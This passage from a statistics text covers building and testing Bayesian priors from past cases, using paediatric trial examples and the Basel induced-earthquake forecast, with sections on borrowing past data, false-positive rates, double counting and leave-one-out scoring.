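Here w is the probability, before the new data arrive, that the past data are relevant. Some trial teams have asked experts to judge this kind of relevance, and Morgan and colleagues included such studies in their review. The new data then change the weight to

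w′ = w·m_past / [w·m_past + (1 − w)·m_vague]

where m_past and m_vague are the probabilities of the new data under each component.

For the children's trial, let p_past be Beta(12.5, 28.5), p_vague be Beta(½,½) and w be one half. If 12 of the 40 children respond, matching the adult result, the weight on the adult data rises to 85%. With 18 responses it is 68%, and with 24 it falls to 12%. The table compares the resulting estimates. The row for the meta-analytic-predictive prior uses a normal approximation on the log-odds scale and, following Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, a half-normal prior on H with a scale of 1.

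| Prior for the children | Estimate after 12 of 40 | After 18 of 40 | After 24 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½,½), no adult data | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| All adult data | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| Power prior, δ = ½ | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Meta-analytic-predictive | 30% | 42% | 57% |
| Robust mixture, w = ½ | 30% | 40% | 58% |

The last two give the adult data almost no influence when the children's results are very different. With 18 responses, which is a moderate disagreement, the mixture still gives the adult data about as much influence as the power prior does.

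Making the vague component vaguer can defeat its purpose. Suppose the analyst uses normal distributions on the log-odds scale, and 24 of 40 patients respond. A vague component with a standard deviation of 2.2, which carries about as much information as one patient, leaves 14% of the weight on the adult data. With a standard deviation of 100, the figure is 86%. The wider component spreads its probability over so many absurd values that it gives almost none to the observed result, so even a badly wrong informative prior fits that result better. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, found that the centre of the vague component can also severely affect errors. They also warn that the posterior may have two peaks, a sign that the conflict is unresolved.

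Software does not always catch a bad vague component. Penn's package reports a standard deviation of 0.456 for a response-rate prior that is 80% Beta(7.61, 14.14) and 20% vague. To produce that figure, the vague component would need a standard deviation of about 1, but no distribution between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5.

A power prior assumes that every old observation is worth the same fixed fraction of a new one. A meta-analytic-predictive prior assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, with differences of a plausible size, and the mixture assumes that the past data are either relevant or useless. The exchangeable model is the most natural starting point for a new injection site, because the past sites all differed somewhat from one another. A vague component is worth adding if the new site's geology might be unlike that of any site in the list.

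### Joining an expert's range to a fitted prior

Suppose a paediatric oncologist expects the drug to work better in children than in adults, and says this opinion should count as much as seeing six responses in ten patients, which is a Beta(6, 4) prior. The analyst also has the power prior from the adult data, Beta(6.5, 14.5).

*Adding imaginary observations* gives Beta(12.5, 18.5), with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. This is right if the oncologist and the adult trial are independent sources about the same quantity. If the oncologist's opinion rests partly on the adult trial, the analyst counts some patients twice. The result also hides the disagreement, as a logarithmic pool with weights of 1 does.

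*Mixing* the two distributions in a linear pool with equal weights gives a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 19 points. It assumes that one of the sources is right but that we don't know which. New data then change the weights, as in a robust mixture. The oncologist's weight rises from 50% to 90% if 24 of the 40 children respond, and falls to about 15% if 12 do.

Broccardo and colleagues recommend building the Basel prior by taking the limits from the expert and the shape from the past cases. With limits of −5 and 1 for a_fb, and the six experiments' mean of −1.59 and standard deviation of 1.00, the result is Beta(4.45, 3.38), stretched between the limits. The method assumes that a_fb cannot fall outside the limits and that the past cases represent the new one. It does not use the expert's opinion about which values within the limits are likely, so it suits an expert who understands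 the physics but has seen few sites.

Mixing is the safest default when the sources disagree or may share evidence, as it is with several experts. Adding observations is reasonable when the expert has separate experience, such as patients who were in none of the trials. The analyst can then discount the expert's imaginary patients with a δ as well.

### Borrowing and false positives

How much weight to give past data is disputed in drug trials, because a trial usually ends in a yes-or-no decision. Regulators have traditionally limited a trial's *false-positive rate*, the chance of declaring success when the drug doesn't work well enough. A trial's *power* is the chance of declaring success when the drug does work well enough. Many statisticians hoped to raise the power without raising the false-positive rate by using a prior that gives past data less weight when they conflict with the trial's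 own data.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that, in many standard trials, using past data can't increase a test's power at a given false-positive rate. The past data are already fixed when a new trial begins, so any method for using them amounts to a list of new results that will count as success. For a one-sided test of a response rate, the most powerful list at any given false-positive rate consists of all results with at least a certain number of responders, and an analyst can use that list without any past data.

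In the children's trial, success means a posterior probability of at least 95% that the response rate exceeds 20%. Without the adult data, this takes 13 responders out of 40. With any of the power prior at δ = ½, the robust mixture or the hierarchical model, it takes 12. The power to detect a true rate of 40% then rises from 87% to 93%, but the false-positive rate at a true rate of 20% also rises, from 4.3% to 8.8%. Raising the required probability until the false-positive rate returns to 4.3% means that success again takes 13 responders, and the power falls back to 87%.

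The proof requires a test that is the most powerful against every alternative, at least among unbiased tests. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) points out that no such test exists for basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once. In these trials, sharing information across diseases can raise the power against the alternatives that matter most.

The risk is larger when a trial borrows only past control patients. If current controls do much better than past ones, the old data make the treatment look better than it is. Weber and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate for the secukinumab design, with 24 treated patients and six on placebo. It was 2% if the true response rate in both groups was 25%, 32% if it was 50%, and 60% if it was 75%. Giving a vague component 20% of the prior's weight cut the last two figures to 19% and 17%. Response rates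 that high would be very unusual, since the prior based on the past trials gave only a 2.5% chance of a placebo rate above about 48%. In the simulations in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), methods with a fixed weight reached false-positive rates near 100% as the past and current patients became more different, while a robust meta-analytic-predictive prior kept the rate under control.

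Borrowing controls can also reduce both kinds of error when the old and new controls are close, a region that *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (2023) calls the "sweet spot". But nobody knows in advance whether a trial will be in it. In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a compromise in which the analyst uses the informative prior but sets upper and lower limits on the false-positive rate in advance. The lower limit is there to prevent a large loss of power. In one version, the test also gradually returns to using only the current data as the gap between old and new controls grows.

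Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"*, reply that this is the wrong standard for an informative prior. The calculation fixes both the true control response and the past result, and lets only the new data vary. If the past data are relevant, the two fixed numbers can't be arbitrarily far apart. In the example they discuss, the model implies that a gap of more than 0.77 between the old and new control averages is unlikely. They argue that an analyst who fears a larger gap should change the model, by allowing for variation between trials or using a heavy-tailed prior, rather than change the decision threshold.

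The children's trial shows what the two sides disagree about. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the trial would succeed 8.8% of the time, whether or not the adults resemble the children. A doctor looking at 12 responders wants to know how likely it is that the rate is 20% or lower. With the power prior, that probability is 3.1%, which is correct only if the prior is correct.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues recommend that, when the external data are relevant, trials replace strict control of false positives with more suitable measures rather than stop borrowing. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance, as Ji describes it, allows this if the agency agrees beforehand. Some investigators already openly accept a higher false-positive rate. *Bayesian methods*, a paper about the sepsis trial TIGRIS, describes a plan to use an earlier trial as an informative prior and states that the false-positive rate will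 exceed 5%.

The reply is persuasive when there are strong reasons to think the past cases are relevant. But their relevance is still a judgement, and averaging over the prior can't reveal that the prior is wrong. An analyst who borrows from past cases should therefore also report the error rates for true values somewhat outside the range of those cases. An earthquake forecaster can similarly calculate how far the forecast would miss if the new site responded more strongly than any site on the list, as Basel did in 2006.

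## When the same data are used twice

Data from Basel's earthquakes helped set the 2017 prior, and were then used to update it and to test the forecast. Each extra use of the same data can make a forecast look more certain or more accurate than it is. The reuse is easy to spot when the case appears in the analyst's own table, but harder when an expert remembers the case, two published lists share it, or a language model's training text describes it.

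### Updating a prior with data it already contains

Suppose 3 of 10 injection sites produce earthquakes that people can feel. Starting from the flat prior Beta(1,1), an analyst gets the posterior Beta(4,8). A colleague then uses Beta(4,8) as the prior, without realising that it already includes the data from the ten sites, and adds the same data again.

| | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Chance that the share exceeds one half |
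|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites counted once | Beta(4,8) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.61 | 11% |
| Sites counted twice | Beta(7,15) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.52 | 4% |

The mean hardly changes, so the error is easy to miss, but the probability that the share exceeds one half falls by almost two thirds without any new information.

Steele and Werndl's *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the mistake with a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring and some hair found at the scene of a murder. The detective can't then cite the earring and hair as further evidence against the visitor, because the suspicion already rests on them. In Bayesian terms, evidence that favours one hypothesis by 5 to 1 would count as 25 to 1 if it were used twice.

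### Re-estimating the past cases

Double counting is harder to notice when an analyst fits a prior to past cases and then uses it to improve the estimates for those same cases. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* warns about this in its rat example. If an analyst fits the prior to all 70 past groups and then updates it with each group's data, every group counts twice, and the estimates look more precise than they are.

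The size of the error is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose each of k cases has an estimate with standard error σ, the true values vary between cases with a known standard deviation H, and their average has a flat prior. The shortcut takes the average of the estimates as if it were exact and updates the resulting prior with case i. It gives the true value for case i a variance of

wσ², where w = H²/(H² + σ²)

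The full calculation gives

wσ² + (1 − w)²(H² + σ²)/k

The extra term is the uncertainty about the average, which the shortcut leaves out. If H equals σ, the shortcut's standard deviation is 13% too small with three cases, 7% too small with six and 0.7% too small with 70. The error shrinks because each case contributes only 1/k of the average. With few cases, the error is larger if the analyst also has to estimate H, because each case then also affects the prior's spread.

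A full hierarchical model removes the problem. If φ stands for the hyperparameters, the model multiplies

p(φ) × Π p(θᵢ | φ) p(yᵢ | θᵢ)

and each observation yᵢ appears in the product exactly once. University of Illinois' *Bayesian Hierarchical Model*, a set of course notes, treats all 71 rat groups together in this way, as a compromise between giving them one common tumour probability and analysing each group alone. In the simple model above, the result for case i is the same as if the analyst had fitted the prior to the other cases, allowed for uncertainty about their average, and then updated it with case i.

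Leaving the case out of a simpler fit can do more harm than using it twice. In the earlier example, pumps at six plants failed 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 times in 20 years. Fitting a prior to all six by maximum likelihood gives Gamma(5.4, 54). Updating it with the five failures at the worst plant gives an expected rate of one failure in 7 years, which counts that plant twice. Without that plant, the other five vary no more than chance would produce, so the fitted prior puts all its probability on a rate of one failure in 14 years. The worst plant's record then has no effect on its estimate. A hierarchical model avoids this because it always gives some probability to real differences between plants.

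### The Basel prior without Basel

Broccardo and colleagues tested their prior on Basel, but they had also used the Basel data to help set it. Those data had moved the prior towards Basel's values, so the forecast started closer to the truth than a real forecast could have.

Among the eight published stimulations, Basel looks less extreme when its own values are included in the average and spread. Its a_fb of 0.10 is 2.0 standard deviations above the average of all eight, and its b of 1.58 is 2.2 above. Compared with the other seven alone, Basel is 3.4 standard deviations above the average for a_fb and 5.3 for b. Counting each of the six experiments once, as in their plot, gives 3.2 and 5.0.

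Part of the reason is that none of n values can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their average, because an extreme value moves the average towards itself and increases the standard deviation. For eight values the limit is 2.47, so Basel's b is almost as far from the average as any of the eight could be.

The main text of the 2017 paper does not report a forecast from a prior that excludes Basel, but the published estimates are enough to approximate one. The next table uses the fitting method in *R/forecast.R* and leaves out KTB's unreliable τ. The last row applies the rate formula to Basel's injected volume, assuming that a_fb and b are independent and that a_fb − 0.8b is normally distributed.

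| | All eight stimulations | Without Basel |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for a_fb, from −5 to 1 | Beta(6.3, 4.8) | Beta(14.8, 13.1) |
| Chance of an a_fb of at least 0.10 | 1.5% | 1 in 26,000 |
| Prior for b, from 0.5 to 2 | Beta(2.3, 4.5) | Beta(8.8, 21.7) |
| Chance of a b of at least 1.58 | 2.0% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| Prior for τ | Gamma(0.67, 0.13) | Gamma(0.66, 0.12) |
| 90% range for earthquakes of magnitude 0.8 or more during injection | 2 to 1,300 | 4 to 270 |

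The fitted values for Basel imply about 800 such earthquakes during the injection. The range from all eight stimulations includes that number, but the range without Basel misses it by a factor of three. Even the second column uses data that were not available before Basel, because Garvin and Newberry came later.

The "1 in 2.7 million" isn't credible, because seven estimates can't support such a precise statement about an eighth site. The figure is so small because the method treats the fitted hyperparameters as exact. If we instead model the sites as normally distributed, with a standard noninformative prior on the uncertain mean and standard deviation, the forecast for a new site is a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom. Basel would still have been a surprise under this forecast, which gives about a 1 in 110 chance of an a_fb as high as Basel's and about a 1 in 800 chance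 of a b as high.

### Reuse in the limits

Refitting only the shapes does not completely remove Basel's influence, because its values also affected the limits. According to *model_prior.distr* (2020), the help page for the function that builds the prior, the default ranges come from the same file of past estimates as the shapes. Basel has the highest estimates of both a_fb and b in Mignan and colleagues' table, and the upper limits are 0.90 and 0.42 above those estimates, respectively.

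An analyst who left the same margins above the values from the other seven stimulations would have set the upper limits at −0.45 for a_fb and 1.50 for b, which would have ruled out both of Basel's values. Taking the limits from experts and physics, as Broccardo and colleagues recommend, is a safeguard only if the experts' reasons do not depend on Basel.

### How much the reuse mattered

A good defence of the Basel test is that its four-hour forecasts take in new earthquakes at every step, and a few earthquakes soon outweigh the prior for the total rate. After ten earthquakes of magnitude 0.8 or more, the estimated rate would be about 18% too low with the prior that excludes Basel and 7% too low with the one that includes it. This difference is small compared with the chance variation in a four-hour count.

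Basel's τ of 1.12 days is also typical, within one standard deviation of the average of the others, and removing it leaves the gamma prior almost unchanged. Reusing the Basel data therefore did little to improve the forecast of how quickly the earthquakes die away.

How unusual Basel looks also depends on the size of earthquake, because its high a_fb and high b partly cancel out in a_fb − mb, where m is the smallest magnitude counted:

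| Smallest magnitude counted | Basel's distance from the average of all eight | Distance from the average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 standard deviations | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more, Basel is only about one standard deviation from the average, and for magnitude 3 it is average. An analyst who based the prior on the rate of those larger earthquakes would have lost little by leaving Basel out. However, the 2017 paper forecast counts of earthquakes of magnitude 0.8 or more, for which Basel is 2.5 standard deviations above the others.

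The defence is weakest for b, because it takes many earthquakes to estimate how their sizes are distributed. Suppose the recorded sizes match Basel's final b of 1.58. After 100 earthquakes, the most probable b would be 1.43 with the prior that includes Basel and 1.20 with the one that excludes it. After 400, the values would be 1.53 and 1.40, and after 1,000, 1.56 and 1.49. After 100 earthquakes, an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more would look about three times as likely with the prior that excludes Basel as with the one that includes it. Reusing the Basel data therefore made early forecasts of the largest earthquake look more accurate than they otherwise would have, and some of that advantage lasted throughout the injection.

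The greatest harm is to forecasts made before pumping starts, which depend entirely on the prior.

A second Basel test is a clearer example. Mignan and colleagues proposed a traffic light rule that stops an injection once an earthquake exceeds a calculated threshold. In their example, the rule must keep the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5.8 or more below 1 in 100,000. They estimated a_fb and b from a moving window of 100 earthquakes. Until the first 100 had occurred, they used estimates from the complete Basel record. They note that a real project would instead need generic values, such as the median or mean of earlier experiments.

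With Basel's own final values, the whole injection has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of such an earthquake, just over the limit. With the medians of the other stimulations (a_fb = −1.6, b = 0.98 and τ = 3.4 days), the chance is about 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the limit, so the rule would have rejected the plan before the first earthquake. Using Basel's own values hides this problem, but it doesn't invalidate the simulations, which showed that the rule meets its target on average when the parameters are right.

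### Whether data that tune a model can also support it

Philosophers of science have long argued about the more general question of whether a good fit to data counts in a model's favour when scientists adjusted the model to fit those data. Many climate scientists think it does not. Their models contain quantities that physics alone can't determine precisely, such as how much particles from human activity cool the planet. They estimate this cooling from past temperatures, so it seems circular to cite the match with those temperatures as evidence for the model.

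Worrall (2010) defends a version of this view in *Error, tests and theory confirmation*. When scientists use data to work out the details of a theory within a framework they already accept, the data support the detailed theory but not the framework. For injection, the earthquakes at a site would support a particular value of τ, but not the assumption that the earthquake rate decays exponentially.

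Steele and Werndl reply that Bayes' rule allows the same data to do both. To compare two frameworks, an analyst calculates how probable the data are under each, averaged over all the values its adjustable quantities might take:

P(data | framework) = Σ P(data | value) × P(value | framework)

Each parameter value must keep the probability it had before the data arrived. The same calculation shows which values fit best and which framework the data favour. A framework can gain because its values fit better on average, or because the values that fit well were more plausible beforehand.

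The ten injection sites show where legitimate use ends. One hypothesis is that exactly half of all sites produce felt earthquakes, in which case the probability that exactly 3 of 10 sites do is 0.117. The rival hypothesis allows the share to take any value.

| How the analyst scores the flexible hypothesis | Probability of 3 in 10 | Compared with "exactly half" |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the flat prior | 0.091 | 0.8 times |
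| Average over Beta(4,8), which already contains the ten sites | 0.195 | 1.7 times |
| Best-fitting share, 0.3 | 0.267 | 2.3 times |

Only the first row is a fair comparison, and it slightly favours "exactly half". In the other two rows, the flexible hypothesis scores higher because the analyst adjusted it to the data before scoring it.

Steele and Werndl find the legitimate kind of double use in published climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) used temperatures from the past two and a half centuries to compare models driven only by human influences with models that also include natural ones. The record narrowed the likely range for the cooling effect of particles from 0–3 units to 0–1.5. All the best-fitting models included natural influences, so the same record also supported models with those influences over models without them.

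Worrall responds to such examples by arguing that some of the data fix the adjustable quantities and only the rest support the framework. Steele and Werndl object that splitting the data this way can discard valuable information, and that Bayes' rule uses all the data both to estimate those quantities and to assess the framework.

Mignan and colleagues made a similar comparison in the earthquake research, ranking formulas for the tail by the *Akaike information criterion*, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the highest likelihood the formula reaches. They used the same tail data to set τ and to compare the formulas, and the exponential ranked best in most cases. The 2k term penalises flexibility to compensate for the advantage a formula gets from tuning.

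Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, judges the reuse of data by what she calls *severity*. A hypothesis gains support by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Reusing data is a problem when it makes a good fit almost certain whether or not the hypothesis is true. By this standard, Mignan and colleagues' check of the rate formula has some value even though they fitted the formula to the same earthquakes, because the formula could still fail, as it did for the first Newberry stimulation of 2014.

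Tuning the parameters to the same data still makes such a check easier to pass. Broccardo and colleagues tested whether the waiting times between Basel's earthquakes followed the fitted formula, but the limits they used assume that the parameters were not estimated from those data. Estimating even one average from the waiting times makes the correct 95% limits about a fifth narrower. Passing the test at Basel is therefore slightly weaker evidence for the formula than it seems.

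Steele and Werndl later qualified their position. In *Model-Selection Theory*, they argue that the usual intuitions in favour of fresh data are too crude. But in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they accept that some methods support part of those intuitions, especially cross-validation, which scores a model on data left out of the fit.

Their Bayesian argument seems right about comparing models, but it does not justify the Basel test, because it requires a prior that does not yet reflect the evidence, and the 2017 prior already took Basel into account. Forecasters also usually want to know how large their errors will be at the next site, and they can't learn that from a close fit to a site that shaped the prior.

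### Experts who already know the cases

An expert's judgement can bring Basel into a prior even if the analyst removes Basel from the data. Mignan and colleagues point out that experts on induced earthquakes necessarily base their judgements on past observations, consciously or intuitively. A seismologist who now gives 2 as the highest plausible b may have chosen it because Basel reached 1.58.

Using the same data twice causes two problems. If the analyst tests the expert's prior on Basel, the test is too easy. If the analyst combines the expert's prior with one fitted to past cases, the combined prior is too narrow, because the shared cases count twice.

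For a proportion, the second error is simple to estimate. Suppose the expert's opinion rests on 20 sites and the analyst's records cover 15, with ten sites in both. Adding the two sets of imaginary observations gives 35, but there are only 25 different sites, so the standard deviation comes out about 15% too small. If the expert knew only the 15 sites in the records, the expert's opinion would contribute nothing new, and adding the two sets would make the standard deviation about 29% too small.

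Asking the expert to ignore a famous case is unlikely to work, because they would have to reconstruct what they would have believed without it. Steele and Werndl admit it is unclear how to construct such a "counterfactual" set of beliefs. Asking which sites the expert had in mind is more practical. The analyst can then remove the overlap from the records or give the expert's imaginary observations less weight. If the analyst can't identify the overlap, a linear pool is safer, because averaging two identical distributions returns the same distribution.

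Experts who know the Basel results can still add information that the records don't contain. For example, an engineer may know that a well's casing leaks, or a geologist may have mapped a nearby fault.

### Sources that share records

Two publications can look like independent evidence even when both use data from the same earthquakes. Five of the 13 stimulations on the list for the Iceland project are also in the 2017 table. An analyst who fitted a prior to each list and then multiplied the two priors would count those five twice.

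Duplicate estimates are hard to recognise when their values differ. Mignan and colleagues list their own estimates of a_fb beside earlier ones by Dinske and Shapiro. The two values for Basel are 0.10 and 0.4, and those for Paradox Valley are −2.40 and −2.6. In a merged spreadsheet, the Basel values could be mistaken for estimates from two strongly responding sites. They differ by the equivalent of a factor of two in the number of earthquakes, but that difference comes from analysing one injection in two ways, not from variation between sites.

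The cost depends on how strongly the errors of the two sources are correlated. If each source has variance v and the correlation is ρ, their average has variance

v(1 + ρ)/2

If two sources each give an estimate with variance v, the average of the two estimates has variance v/2 when the sources are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.75v, so an analyst who assumes independence gets a standard deviation 18% too small. If the sources are copies of each other, the average is no more precise than either one.

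The same thing happens in medicine when an analyst combines a meta-analysis with a trial that the meta-analysis already includes. The analyst can usually find the overlap by comparing the trials' registration numbers, but not by searching for matching titles.

### Language models that have read the outcomes

A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Basel, so its prior for such a site may already reflect what happened there, even if the prompt mentions only the depth, the rock and the planned volume. Changing the city's name helps little, because a five-kilometre well in a Swiss city in 2006 is easy to identify.

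An analyst can ask the model what happened at the site. If it answers correctly, the case can't serve as a test. If it answers wrongly or refuses, the case may still be unsuitable, because the model may have learned the outcome in a form that influences its estimates.

The cleanest remedy is to test the model, with web search switched off, on a case whose outcome became public only after its training data ended. The training date matters more than the date of the injection, since the training data of a 2026 model could include results from decades of projects. Such tests will accumulate slowly because there are few new injections each year. Until there are enough of them, an analyst can use the model's prior for a new site but should not combine it with a prior from published cases as if the two were separate evidence.

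### Tracing each number to its source

The most reliable protection is a list of every number in the forecast and the cases behind it. For the Basel forecast it might begin like this:

| Ingredient | Source | Basel's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of the priors for a_fb and b | Estimates from past stimulations | Large |
| Limits of those priors | Range of the same estimates | Large, and easy to miss |
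| Prior for τ | The same estimates | Small |
| Exponential tail | An earlier study of Basel, then tests on seven tails | Basel suggested the formula |
| Cut-off magnitude of 0.8 | The complete Basel record | Not available at the start |
| Flow rate | The record of actual pumping | The operator reduced it because of the earthquakes |

The last three rows are easy to overlook because they are not part of the prior. Until the 2017 study, researchers had demonstrated the exponential tail only for Basel. The flow record may also reveal information that was not available beforehand. Mignan's copy shows the flow falling from 4,681 to 2,627 cubic metres a day within half an hour on the last day of injection, so a replay that uses this record as the plan includes a reduction that nobody had scheduled.

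An entry for a past case should identify it by its well and dates, because several papers may report the same injection under different names. An entry for an expert's answer should list the cases the expert mentioned and the date of the interview. For a language model, the entry should give the version and the date its training data ends.

The analyst can then remove a case from every row and rebuild the forecast. For Basel, this means refitting the shapes, resetting the limits, choosing the cut-off from the first earthquakes and using the flow the operator had planned at the time. Some rows, such as an expert's memory or the choice of formula, can't be rebuilt. If these rows could have influenced the result, the analyst should treat the forecast for that case as an illustration of the method and use other data to test it.

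## Testing a prior with only a few cases

A forecaster can test a prior in four increasingly demanding ways: by simulating data from it, leaving out one past case at a time, replaying a past case as if it were happening live, or publishing a forecast before the event. The forecaster must make some decisions before each test, because changing the limits or dropping a case after seeing the result is fitting the prior again.

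### Why a good fit does not test the prior

In their 2017 paper on Basel, Broccardo and colleagues tested the goodness of fit by replacing the time of each earthquake with the expected number of earthquakes up to then, calculated from the fitted rate formula. If the formula is right, these new times should be evenly spread, apart from chance variation, and at Basel they were. But this is a weak test of the prior, because the formula's parameters were estimated from the same earthquakes, and by the end of the sequence the prior had little effect on the estimates. The curves overlapped for all four versions of the parameters tested, including the maximum likelihood estimates, which ignore the prior.

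A very bad prior would also have passed this test. If an analyst had given τ a gamma prior with a shape of 1 and a mean of 100 days, the forecast when pumping stopped at Basel would have been about 17,800 more earthquakes, whereas the fitted formula implies about 200. Once those 200 had occurred, the estimate of τ would have been within 0.001 days of the estimate from the data alone, and the fit would have looked just as good. The test is evidence for the rate formula, but to test the prior, an analyst has to score forecasts made before there are enough data to outweigh the prior.

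### Simulating data from the prior

The easiest test, which needs no new data, is to simulate earthquakes from the prior and ask an expert whether the results look possible, as with the joint prior for a_fb and b.

Fitting a gamma prior for τ by maximum likelihood to one value per experiment gives Gamma(0.59, 0.11). This fit averages the two 2014 Newberry values and leaves out KTB's doubtful value. Of 1,000 draws, about 80 would be shorter than 2.4 hours and about 13 longer than 30 days. At Basel's final rate of 178 earthquakes a day, the middle 90% of draws imply between 8 and 3,400 earthquakes after pumping stops. A geologist might accept the upper figure but object that pressure in a large volume of rock can't fade in two hours. The shortest reliable τ in the table is about five hours.

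Simulation can expose problems with priors that look harmless. Zhong (2025), in *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru*, uses a model in which every earthquake triggers others at an initial rate of K exp[α(m − M₀)], where m is its magnitude and M₀ the smallest magnitude counted. K and α each have a flat prior from 0 to 10. With both at their prior mean of 5, one earthquake three units above M₀ would trigger aftershocks at an initial rate of 16 million per unit of time. Zhong cites earlier work showing that the fitting software is robust to the choice of prior, so this may do no harm when the record is long, but without a long record the prior would be useless for forecasting.

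Very wide results are also a warning. In *Updating induced seismic hazard assessments during hydraulic stimulation experiments in underground laboratories*, Gischig, Rinaldi and colleagues (2025) forecast ground shaking before the first injections at a laboratory in the Bedretto tunnel in the Swiss Alps. The 10th and 90th percentiles of their forecast differed by a factor of up to a million, which they describe as unreasonably high.

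Before running the simulations, the analyst should fix the injection plan and the smallest earthquake magnitude to count, and have the expert write down which results would be impossible. Otherwise they can easily find a reason to accept any result. Even then, the test can only reject absurd priors, because a prior can produce believable earthquakes and still be centred in the wrong place.

### Leaving out one case at a time

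In a *leave-one-case-out test*, the analyst refits the prior without one past case, forecasts that case, and repeats this for every case. The analyst has to fix several things first:

- which stimulations count as one case, since those from one experiment should leave the fit together
- which doubtful values to exclude
- the distribution family and the fitting method
- any physical limits, and where they came from
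- the width of the intervals and the score

The limits are the easiest to overlook. Leaving a case out of the fit does not help if someone set the limits to include it, as with Basel. A gamma distribution has no upper limit, so τ avoids this problem. But a left-out case could still have influenced the choice of family, because Broccardo and colleagues chose the gamma distribution after seeing all six experiments.

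For Basel, the test goes like this:

1. Remove Basel's 1.12 days. The other five values are 0.22, 0.28, 3.36, 12.59 and 14.13 days.
2. Their mean is 6.12 days. The logarithm of the mean is 1.811 and the mean of the logarithms is 0.721, a difference of 1.090.
3. Solve ln a − ψ(a) = 1.090, the maximum likelihood equation used earlier. The shape is 0.571, and dividing by the mean gives a rate of 0.0934 per day.
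4. Find the 5th and 95th percentiles of this distribution, which are 0.05 and 22.4 days. Basel's value is inside.
5. Calculate the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. Here it is 0.571 ln 0.0934 − ln Γ(0.571) − 0.429 ln 1.12 − 0.0934 × 1.12, or −1.95.

The same steps for every experiment give this table:

| Experiment left out | Actual τ (days) | Prior from the other five | 90% interval (days) | Percentile of actual τ | Log score |
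|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTB, 1994 | 0.22 | Gamma(0.75, 0.120) | 0.14 to 20.9 | 7th | −1.45 |
| Garvin, 2011 | 0.28 | Gamma(0.72, 0.114) | 0.12 to 21.2 | 9th | −1.47 |
| Basel, 2006 | 1.12 | Gamma(0.57, 0.093) | 0.05 to 22.4 | 30th | −1.95 |
| Newberry, 2014 | 3.36 | Gamma(0.51, 0.091) | 0.03 to 21.6 | 55th | −2.67 |
| Newberry, 2012 | 12.59 | Gamma(0.57, 0.148) | 0.03 to 14.0 | 94th | −4.50 |
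| Paradox Valley, 1994 | 14.13 | Gamma(0.59, 0.169) | 0.03 to 12.7 | 96th | −4.93 |

Five of the six intervals contain the actual value, and the scores add up to −17.0. The prior fitted to all six experiments at once contains every value in its 90% interval, and its scores add up to −15.3. The difference of 1.7 means that this prior gives the six values a joint density about five times as high, but only because it was fitted to them.

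### What six cases can prove

Five successes out of six sounds close to 90%, but many other success rates would also explain it:

| True coverage of the intervals | Chance that all six succeed | Chance that exactly five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 26% | 39% |
| 60% | 5% | 19% |

The observed result is slightly more likely if the intervals cover 80% than if they cover 90%, and only about half as likely if they cover 60%. Even a perfect record would not have been conclusive, since intervals that cover only 60% produce one about 5% of the time. It takes about 70 independent cases to have a roughly 80% chance of noticing that intervals stated as 90% cover only 80%.

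The six tests are not independent, because any two of the fitted priors share four of their five values. Removing the longest τ also shifts the refitted prior toward shorter values, which makes the omitted τ look more extreme.

Dividing one case into many short forecasts doesn't solve the problem. A replay of Basel can produce dozens of four-hour forecasts, but they all depend on the same rock. *Earthquake magnitude dependence* (2026), which compares formulas for predicting the size of the next earthquake, accounts for dependence by grouping earthquakes into clusters before calculating how uncertain the result is. For a test of a prior, the natural cluster is the whole site.

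A single held-out case provides even less evidence. *Deep learning forecasts the spatiotemporal evolution of fluid-induced microearthquakes* (2025) trained a neural network on one stimulation from EGS Collab, an underground experiment in the United States, adjusted it on a second and tested it on a third. Forecasts 15 seconds ahead explained 97% of the variance in the third. But the network received fresh measurements at every step, and running totals change little in 15 seconds, so a forecast of no change might also have done well. All three stimulations came from one project, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would forecast at a new site.

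### Scores that reward sharp and honest probabilities

Counting hits and misses ignores most of the information in a forecast. An interval from zero to a thousand days would have contained all six outcomes but been too wide to be useful. An outcome just outside the interval also counts the same as one far outside it.

The log score uses the whole distribution. It rewards a forecaster for concentrating probability near the value that occurs and punishes one who gave that value almost none. Unlike Cooke's calibration score, it is also a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honesty. If the true probabilities are p and the forecast says q, the expected loss from the mismatch is

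Σ p ln(p/q)

which is zero only when q equals p. The unit is the *nat*. A lead of one nat means that one forecast gave the observed data 2.7 times as much probability as the other. Only differences between scores matter, since measuring τ in hours instead of days would lower every score in the table by 3.18.

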